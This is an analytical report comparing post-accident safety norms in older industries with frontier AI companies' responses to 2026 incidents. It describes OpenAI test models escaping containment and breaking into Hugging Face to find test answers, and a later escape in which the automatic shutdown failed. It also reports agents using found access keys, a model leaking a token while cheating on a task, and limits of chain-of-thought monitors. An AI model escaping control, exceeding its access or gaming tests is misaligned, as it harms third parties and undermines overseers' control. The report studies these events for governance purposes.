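A fatal accident at an American coal mine cut the risk there by 85 percent, but at any other mine by only 2.5 to 3 percent. Thousands of mines shared that smaller reduction, however. If all had similar risks, the reduction across about 35 other mines would prevent more accidents in total than the 85 percent reduction at one. The effect at other mines also grew stronger three or four years after the accident, when the mine where it happened was already losing some of its improvement. BYU News attributes this later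 strengthening to tighter regulation. The data contain about 39 fatal accidents a year, so effects of this size would overlap heavily, and the percentage is better evidence that risk fell at other mines than of how much it fell.

Broekema expects that companies are most likely to lose lessons from outside, because these must first enter the organisation and then reach the people who need them. The railroad results suggest that an outside agency can overcome this disadvantage if it can also write the lesson into a rule.

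The accidents in nuclear power, chemicals, drugs, oil and self-driving cars allow a rough comparison.

| Accident | First suspension | Practice that survived | Who enforced it | Known defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No industry-wide pause by choice; the NRC stopped issuing licences | Peer inspection | INPO, backed by the insurer and the NRC | Peach Bottom's owner, arguably Davis-Besse's |
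| Tylenol, 1982 | About five weeks until Johnson & Johnson announced the capsules' return | Sealed packages | FDA | None on record |
| Bhopal, 1984 | No industry-wide pause | Responsible Care | The trade association, with outside certifiers from 2005 | Companies that reportedly resigned; "drifters" that changed little |
| Tylenol, 1986 | Permanent for Johnson & Johnson's capsules, three months for Contac | Sealed capsules | Customers and retailers, later the FDA | Makers of about 12 of 50 products by 1994 |
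| Northwick Park, 2006 | No industry-wide pause | One volunteer first in riskier trials | European regulators | None on record |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Six months without new deepwater permits, by government order | Audited safety-management systems | The federal government | None on record |
| Tempe, 2018 | About a week to nine months | Two-person crews in Pennsylvania; written industry practices | State guidance for crews; nobody for the written practices | None on record, though Ford and Toyota were missing from the consortium's 2023 list |

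The length of the first suspension does not reliably predict which safety practices last. Uber suspended road testing for nine months, but the industry kept only modest practices, whereas the nuclear utilities created INPO without voluntarily pausing. The practices with the strongest record of lasting were backed by someone who could stop a company from operating or selling. Responsible Care lasted without such backing, but its members made no better progress on pollution than other companies. Sealed capsules are a partial exception, since most manufacturers adopted them before the FDA required them.

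Who appears in the defectors column depends as much on how closely members were inspected as on how they behaved. Peach Bottom is listed because INPO inspected it closely and INPO's papers became public. The self-driving consortium has no known cheats, but there is no mention in its announcements of anyone checking.

Seven accidents are too few to separate the effect of enforcement from other causes, and two of them involved the same product. They are also all famous cases, so the table omits accidents after which companies changed nothing. Regulators may choose to enforce practices that companies would have kept anyway, as the FDA partly did with sealed capsules. The Tempe accident is too recent to show whether the practices that followed it will last as long as INPO's inspections.

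### When fading is reasonable

Some declines in safety effort correct an earlier overreaction. Companies that hurricanes narrowly missed held extra cash afterwards even though they were in no more danger than before, and investors valued that extra cash less than the cash the companies already had. It was an improvement when their cash holdings returned to normal after 21 months. If the first reaction to an industrial accident is equally exaggerated, a critic who measures every later reduction against that peak will mistake sensible reductions for complacency.

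When accidents are rare, a few years without one is a weak reason to relax, though managers might give it. If a manager thinks a mine is equally likely to have a fatal accident once in 250 years or once in 125, five years without one should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to 49.5 percent. Dessaint and Matray use similar reasoning to argue that the managers they studied had not been learning from experience, because two years without a hurricane is far too short a time to justify a complete reversal. The fading is reasonable only if the first reaction was excessive.

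Industrial accidents also differ from hurricanes because they can reveal a fault that other companies share. The near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977 was a real warning to other owners of the same kind of reactor. When coal mines relaxed their extra care, the risk of a fatal accident appears to have risen again, so that care had been helping. The accident figures don't show whether it was worth its cost.

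Reducing safety effort can be sensible for one company but bad for its industry. In the invented example, the norm cut the risk by one point, but managers first believed it cut the risk by three. Once they corrected this error, they would drop the norm, even though the industry as a whole gains from it. A penalty would solve this problem, but better information would not.

Broekema adds that lessons go out of date and that a rushed response to a crisis can produce rules that solve nothing and create new problems. Broekema's definition of forgetting covers only unintended loss, so dropping such a rule after a review does not count. But a deliberate decision can still be a bad one, like Uber's switch to one-person test crews.

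## What the record predicts for a first serious frontier-AI incident

In most of the earlier industries, companies agreed on shared safety practices only after an accident. Frontier AI companies had already been publishing safety policies for almost three years when an OpenAI test in July 2026 led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then, two of the leading developers had given themselves more freedom to depart from their policies.

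### The voluntary norms before July 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. It consisted of conditional promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

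At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025 (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "deemed intolerable", and the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. However, each company chose its own thresholds, there was no inspector or penalty, and a company could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

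METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. Ten months after the Seoul deadline, six of the sixteen signatories were missing from the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. METR, which evaluates AI models, may count only policies of a certain kind, so a company's absence does not prove it broke its promise.

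Companies were also slow to keep an earlier promise. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had reportedly not done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Part of the norm became law without an accident. By 2026 California, New York and the European Union had adopted rules requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a document to meet such rules, separate from its older safety policy. Anthropic still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A company might therefore be able to weaken its most demanding promises without breaking any of these rules.

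### How OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their policies

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Even with these conditions, OpenAI could cite a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason to relax its own.

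Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026. Its earlier policy had implied that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved many of the stricter safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

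An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model until it had strong enough protections. One is a clear lead over every competitor. The other is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the catastrophic risks. Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when keeping a promise to delay would set Anthropic back the most.

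Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the 2023 policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", and that the second version extended the exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In their account, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

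Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic had kept all its existing protections and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund still feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also noted that the new version omitted cyber operations, which the old one had listed as a capability under assessment. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does cover cyberattacks, the kind of harm that followed in July.

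Barkett and colleagues, writing after the July incident, suggest checking whether a company's revisions follow new information about safety, which would indicate learning, or competitive events, which would indicate slipping standards. OpenAI's clause is explicitly about competition. Anthropic gave reasons of both kinds. It blamed competition and an "anti-regulatory political climate", but also said its tests could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high.

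By this test, the two revisions look more like slipping than learning. But two revisions are little evidence, and the companies chose which reasons to publish. Anthropic also tightened its policy slightly in April 2026, when it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of its risk reports.

### How frontier AI compares with nuclear power and offshore oil

Six conditions help explain why the nuclear utilities built lasting peer inspection through INPO and the offshore oil companies built something weaker.

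| Condition | Nuclear power after Three Mile Island | Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon | Frontier AI in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | A few dozen | A few dozen | About a dozen with published safety policies |
| Can outsiders tell firms apart? | Hardly | Hardly: shares in offshore drillers fell generally | For everyday reliability, but hardly for rare disasters |
| Shared insurance | A mutual insurer that uses INPO's ratings | A mutual insurer that ignores peer safety ratings | No mutual insurer for catastrophes |
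| Regulator able to punish | Can close a plant | Can withhold permits | No American operating licence to revoke |
| Visibility of harm | High for an accident, low for a near miss | High for a spill | Often low before a model's release |
| Rivals beyond reach | Few, because regulation limited competition | Companies that stay out of the scheme | Foreign developers |

AI companies should find it easier to cooperate because there are so few of them. Each has a large stake in the industry's reputation, and defectors are easier to identify among twelve companies than among the 1,500 in the American chemical industry.

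Outsiders' ignorance should also give the companies a reason to cooperate, because it makes an accident at one company more likely to damage the reputations of the others. Trout argues that consumers can compare chatbots' day-to-day reliability, but that business customers struggle to foresee the consequences of relying on them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add that most outside assessments use only public information and products. They define four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the first. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

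A shared reputation can encourage secrecy as well as inspection. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal damaging information about both companies. Other nuclear utilities then pressed for a settlement, and the two companies abruptly settled out of court. AI companies would have the same reason to keep quiet about what they know of one another.

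Insurance offers much less help. Several start-ups and two large insurers, Chubb and Munich Re, were selling AI policies by late 2025, but these covered only small and medium-sized product failures. Trout wants the law to make the leading developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual they own jointly. American reactors already had liability insurance from a pool run by ordinary insurers before Three Mile Island, and it did not prevent the accident. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals are better at making their members careful. The argument is reasonable, but it rests largely on the nuclear example, and Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the paper.

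The lack of a licence is a more serious difference. Governments have other ways to stop an AI model's release, but INPO could rely on a regulator with permanent power to close any plant. Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies with Boeing. Before two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that federal regulators were supposed to oversee. AI companies write their own safety policies, test their models against them and decide whether the models pass.

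Harm from AI can also be harder to see than an oil spill, because a company may use a new model internally before anyone outside has heard of it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine internal use as well as products. The July incident supports their case because it began during a test.

Foreign competition may be the largest obstacle. Ohio utilities did not compete with Soviet reactors for customers, but AI companies compete across borders. China's Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments, yet METR's list contains no Chinese company. Strict rules in one country might also lead a developer to move, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) pointed out.

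The frontier AI industry has few firms and a shared reputation, two of the conditions that encouraged the nuclear utilities to cooperate. But it lacks the mutual insurer and the licensing regulator that made it hard for the utilities to stop cooperating.

### What researchers expected an accident to do

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market first, do not compete by neglecting safety. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe products. AI companies faced weaker pressures of this kind.

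"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five factors that help competitors cooperate. Companies are more likely to invest in safety if they trust one another, if they all gain a lot when everyone does so, and if they all lose a lot when nobody does. They are also more likely to do so if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by cheating while the others comply. An accident mainly shows companies how much they could all lose. It does not by itself reduce what a company gains by cheating or loses by being careful alone, and Anthropic said it changed its policy because of what it would lose by being careful alone.

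Some people hope that a limited disaster would be a "Chernobyl moment" that makes AI developers cooperate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of a race between two developers to argue that such a warning would probably change little. In a simplified version of the argument, a company compares the value of winning, *L*, with that of coming second, *F*:

$$L = V - q_1 D, \qquad F = S - q_2 D$$

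Here $V$ and $S$ are the rewards for first and second place, and $D$ is the loss each company would suffer from a disaster, whoever caused it. The chance of disaster is $q_1$ if the company wins and $q_2$ if its competitor does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to a company, second place is worth nothing, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent either way. If a disaster would mean a loss of 500, winning is worth 50 on average and coming second is worth −50. If a warning then convinces the company that the loss would be 1,000, winning is worth 0 and coming second −100. The company is more frightened, but winning is still worth 100 more than coming second.

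A company that thinks it is safer than its competitor has even more reason to race after the warning, because it now believes the competitor's victory would be more dangerous than it had thought. But if the company were also liable for a penalty of 1,200 when it caused a disaster, winning would be worth −120 and it would rather come second.

This result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that a competitor would carry on and create a similar danger, so stopping would not protect the company. The second is that second place is worth almost nothing, but Askell and colleagues note that later entrants to a market often do better than the pioneers. Toyota and Nvidia paused their road tests in 2018 although most competitors did not. The model's conclusion about penalties is more convincing because it matches what happened in nuclear power and chemicals.

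A limited disaster can also fail as a warning because people interpret it narrowly. Only a few specialists thought the 1977 near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant mattered for other plants. An AI company could likewise describe a model's escape from a test environment as a software bug that it has since fixed.

Researchers disagree about how far lessons from older disasters apply to AI. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, say that AI is less novel than its developers suppose and shows familiar warning signs, including "symbolic compliance", in which staff follow safety procedures that no longer reduce any risk. Barkett and colleagues draw on similar disasters but concede that AI failures are harder to measure than a worn seal, and that AI companies think about safety far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*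 (2025) reviews comparisons between AI and nuclear technology and warns against generalising from a single case. This objection applies strongly to INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, because no other industry in the record built peer inspection as powerful.

Independent auditing might suit AI better than INPO's method. Inspectors from a rival AI company could learn valuable secrets, just as inspectors from a rival oil company could have learned what a company knew about the geology. Brundage and colleagues propose outside auditors with access to confidential records, and another body that could withdraw their accreditation. They also want new ways to pay auditors, since an auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient.

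### Six predictions

The predictions below date from December 2026, months after the incident, so a match with the companies' first reactions would be much weaker evidence than a successful forecast. The fifth and sixth are fairer tests because they will take years to settle. Researchers published versions of the fifth before July 2026. The percentages are rough judgements because the record contains too few cases to calculate them.

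1. The company responsible suspends more of its work, and for longer, than any competitor does by choice (90 percent). The source cases are Uber in 2018, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026. A competitor that voluntarily halted comparable work for longer would refute this.

2. Fewer than half of the other leading developers suspend comparable work by choice within a month (80 percent). The source case is the Uber death, after which only Toyota and Nvidia are on record as doing so. If half or more of the leading AI developers stopped, the prediction would be wrong.

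3. Voluntary suspensions last weeks or months (80 percent). The source cases are Uber's road tests and Contac capsules. Johnson & Johnson's permanent withdrawal of capsules is an exception, but it had caplets to sell instead. This prediction fails if an AI company is still voluntarily suspending a major activity a year after the incident, unless it has found a substitute.

4. Companies correct the specific fault and leave similar weaknesses elsewhere (65 percent). The source cases are the fire rules that followed Browns Ferry and the guidance on first doses that followed Northwick Park, both of which proved too narrow. The prediction would be wrong if, within a year, most leading AI developers let outside inspectors examine parts of their work that the incident did not involve.

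5. Shared safety rules last only if somebody outside the group can impose a serious cost on a company that ignores them (75 percent). The source cases are INPO, which had such backing, and Responsible Care in the 1990s, which did not. Trout made much the same argument in 2025, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reached a similar conclusion about liability. A purely voluntary scheme whose members were still measurably safer than non-members after three years would refute it.

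6. Without another serious incident, companies weaken some of their new voluntary measures within three years (60 percent). The source case is American coal mines, where the protection that followed a fatal accident began to weaken after about two years. AI companies may move faster, because Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The prediction fails if the leading developers keep all their new measures for three years although no law, insurer or customer requires them.

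## What individual AI companies changed after July 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in the three months after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company and later postponed training its next model, but said no incident had caused the delay. No other leading developer is on record as pausing because of the break-in.

### The break-in and its disclosure

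In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It meant to keep them in an isolated environment, but they got out. Although nobody had told them to attack another company, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and looked there for answers to the test.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions by themselves, had attacked it. It also went to the police before it knew whose agents they were. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators connected the attack to their own test, and OpenAI (2026) said so publicly the next day.

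The damage was limited. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other online services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products. But *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) pointed out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The break-in counts as a focusing event under Birkland's definition mainly because it showed that greater harm was possible.

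OpenAI had missed several warnings. The company admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, and another found related activity on 27 June. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after an internal service failed, but the people in charge of it did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. As with the near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977, some people had the information in time, but it did not reach those who could have acted on it.

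### What the reporting laws left out

No state law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but according to Booth, an incident counts only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The New York law also does not take effect until January 2027. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, said that with such a high threshold, "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

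Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version the governor signed. By contrast, American nuclear utilities must report even harmless events that trigger a safety system.

The law therefore did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but the company had little practical choice. Hugging Face had already published its own account and was reconstructing the attack when OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI was slower to notify the authorities in another case. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that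 the agent reached individual patients' records. The company may have discovered the case late, so the delay does not prove that it was hiding anything, but a law with a lower threshold would have set a deadline for reporting it.

### Six days for the outside reviewers

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the models' behaviour. It also had the security company CrowdStrike check its understanding of the attack. METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

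Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that three reviewers had six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts. They could not read everything, so they relied heavily on Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity had begun in May and continued until 19 July. It did not give the reviewers access to the unreleased model behind 95 percent of the agents. The reviewers received a much fuller set of data only near the end, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said it greatly changed their understanding of what had happened.

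Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with inviting respected researchers, but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They accept that OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for these limits. But Uber could not set such terms after the death in Tempe, because the NTSB did not need its permission to investigate. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR reviewers, argued that the public should not have to depend on companies to volunteer for such reviews.

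### What OpenAI and Anthropic did, by date

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the stage that usually comes first, in which a model is trained on a very large body of text. Astra, which appears several times in the table, was an OpenAI model still unreleased in August.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Duration | Stated reason | Did it follow an incident? |
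|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Lifted in stages | Hugging Face incident | Yes |
| 7 August | OpenAI slowed work on Astra | Much of it still paused on 18 August | Astra's possible ability to mount severe cyberattacks | No |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run was still on hold on 26 August | Hugging Face incident and Astra | Partly |
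| 12 September | Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company | Continuing | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face incident | Partly, at a competitor |
| About 25 September (announced) | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October | A second escape, on 20 September | Yes |
| 28 September | OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | The model fell short of OpenAI's safety standard | No single incident |
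| 18 November | OpenAI published safety rules for research, internal use and release | Continuing | Managing risk at every stage | Indirectly |
| November | Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, into January | Better security and alignment | No, according to Anthropic |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before a new leading model helps to improve later ones | Experimental, for each such model | To begin limiting how fast AI improves AI | No |

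### Two reasons for OpenAI's August pause

The halt in late July has the clearest connection to the break-in. OpenAI ordered the halt immediately afterwards, before announcing any concern about Astra. It also shut down and encrypted the unreleased model that had driven the attack, and barred researchers from using it.

On 7 August OpenAI gained a second reason for caution. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the break-in.

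According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the framework already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. Keeping that commitment would have slowed work on Astra even without the Hugging Face incident. Some of the August response was therefore OpenAI following an older voluntary norm.

OpenAI has described the connection between the Hugging Face incident and its safety changes in different ways. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the two-week pause, says the incident and Astra had both added urgency. At a briefing the same day, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company presented them as part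 of a broader tightening as models became more capable. A week later, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening safeguards "in response to this incident and, separately," because of Astra.

These accounts are compatible if both causes mattered, but they don't show how long the pause would have lasted with only one. OpenAI did not publish the start and end dates of the two-week pause, so it's unclear whether it began before or after the finding about Astra. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

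The pause was also partial. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and product work. Toyota and Nvidia had likewise kept testing their self-driving cars on private tracks in 2018.

### Monitoring that OpenAI had left off

The new monitoring rules are easier to trace to the break-in. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They covered many of its main training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work, but not the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

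That estimate is probably too favorable. OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitoring, so it is weak evidence that the monitors would catch something unfamiliar. Forlini also notes that research, some of it by Anthropic, has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

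OpenAI also ran the same kind of test with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. It had originally left off some safeguards deliberately, to measure the most the models could do. Uber had similarly switched off Volvo's emergency braking to test its own system.

From August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, for any purpose. The system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would use about 20 percent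 as much computing power as the work it covered.

OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on who must respond to a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. These rules address the failure in which what one team observed in May did not inform another team's response in July. The company began rewarding models in training for stopping when a task turned out to be impossible, and for ignoring instructions from agents with no authority over them. Both changes apply to much more than cyberattack tests, so OpenAI treated the break-in as more than a software fault at one point in its systems.

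### The second escape

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced these rules, another of its research models escaped from a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

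The incident was a fairly clear test of the August reforms, and it showed that OpenAI had improved its ability to detect an escape more than its ability to stop one. The monitors raised an alert within their 30-minute target. But stopping the model took far longer than the new rules allowed for the most serious alerts, even though a person had known of the problem almost immediately.

About five days later OpenAI announced another pause, which covered training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models and lasted until 1 October. OpenAI had said it would resume once it had confirmed that its fixes worked and had tried harder to defeat them. It decided not to continue training the model that had escaped, and it planned to start a new run with better alignment.

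The July break-in was not the only safety incident behind OpenAI's September pause. In the same week as the pause, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used access keys they found online to obtain data from the US Census Bureau. It also disclosed that a model had published a researcher's private access token while trying to cheat on a mathematics task. The Senate was already investigating the Hugging Face breach. If a first escape alone would have led to a shorter pause, the accumulation of cases explains part of the September response.

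On 28 September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had also identified persistence as one of the causes of the July break-in, because its agents had rarely given up on tasks that seemed impossible. The company therefore seems to have applied something it learned in July, although it did not say so. It announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, so it may also have had its audience there in mind.

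### From a proposal to a set of rules

Also on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like the one Aurora makes for its driverless trucks. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models improve.

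By 18 November OpenAI required a review before a model could move between research, internal use and public release, the three stages set out in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company also trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

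The 35-second limit corrects the specific failure of 20 September. The reviews are a broader change, because before July OpenAI had concentrated its strongest safeguards on products and had fewer for models under test. But OpenAI wrote these rules itself and can change them. It was already revising the Preparedness Framework, whose promise about critical cyber abilities had contributed to the August pause, and the revision could strengthen or weaken that promise.

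### Anthropic's evaluators and its six-week delay

In the weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic announced that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. TechSpot reports that three organisations were affected. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for such incidents, or at least to publish what it had found.

Anthropic did not announce a pause when OpenAI did. Jackson and Ford criticised its silence, given its earlier statements in favour of pausing and its own security incidents. That silence is harder to explain than Waymo's decision to keep driving in 2018, because Waymo could claim that its cars would have avoided the Uber crash, while Anthropic had found the same kind of failure in its own models.

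Anthropic first changed direction publicly on 12 September, when its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay argued that developers must slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) says the essay gives two reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

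In the essay, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. It did not wait for competitors, and the evaluators had started work by late November. Amodei admitted that Anthropic's existing safety reports were limited because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators who see the company's daily work should depend less on such choices than METR and Redwood's reviewers did in their six days at OpenAI. They are also the closest thing to peer inspection that any AI company introduced in 2026, although they are not specialists from rival companies and no other company sees a rating. A White House accord has since encouraged the rest of the industry to take similar steps.

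On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

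Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had occurred. This rules out a breach at Anthropic as the trigger, but not the influence of the OpenAI incident, which Amodei had cited in September as a reason to slow down. The simplest reading is that the incident helped change Amodei's general view of the risk and that Anthropic later chose this delay for other reasons. Even so, the delay is poor evidence for the effect of a single accident.

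Some readers doubted that the pause was a real sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. The embedded evaluators could answer the question more reliably if their access covers how Anthropic uses its computers. A third commenter noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, which would be a sacrifice whether or not the pause changed the training schedule.

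Anthropic's six-week delay was longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, which complicates the prediction that the company responsible for an incident would suspend more work, for longer, than any competitor did by choice. However, OpenAI stopped work already under way and had to restart it, while Anthropic postponed something it had not begun. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for an unknown period. The prediction still holds if "comparable work" means work a company is already doing, but Anthropic's delay comes closer to refuting it than anything a competitor did after the Uber crash.

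Under its third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei describes this as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic was willing to impose only 14 days on itself, a fraction of the wait it wanted for everyone. The simple cost model predicts this, since a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors. Anthropic calls the 14-day period experimental, so the company could lengthen it. Amodei still rejects a general halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable".

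### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers

Meta also announced after the break-in that its models had hacked real systems during testing. The disclosure was useful because it showed that the problem extended beyond two companies. But it is Meta's only publicly known step, and it does not amount to a pause.

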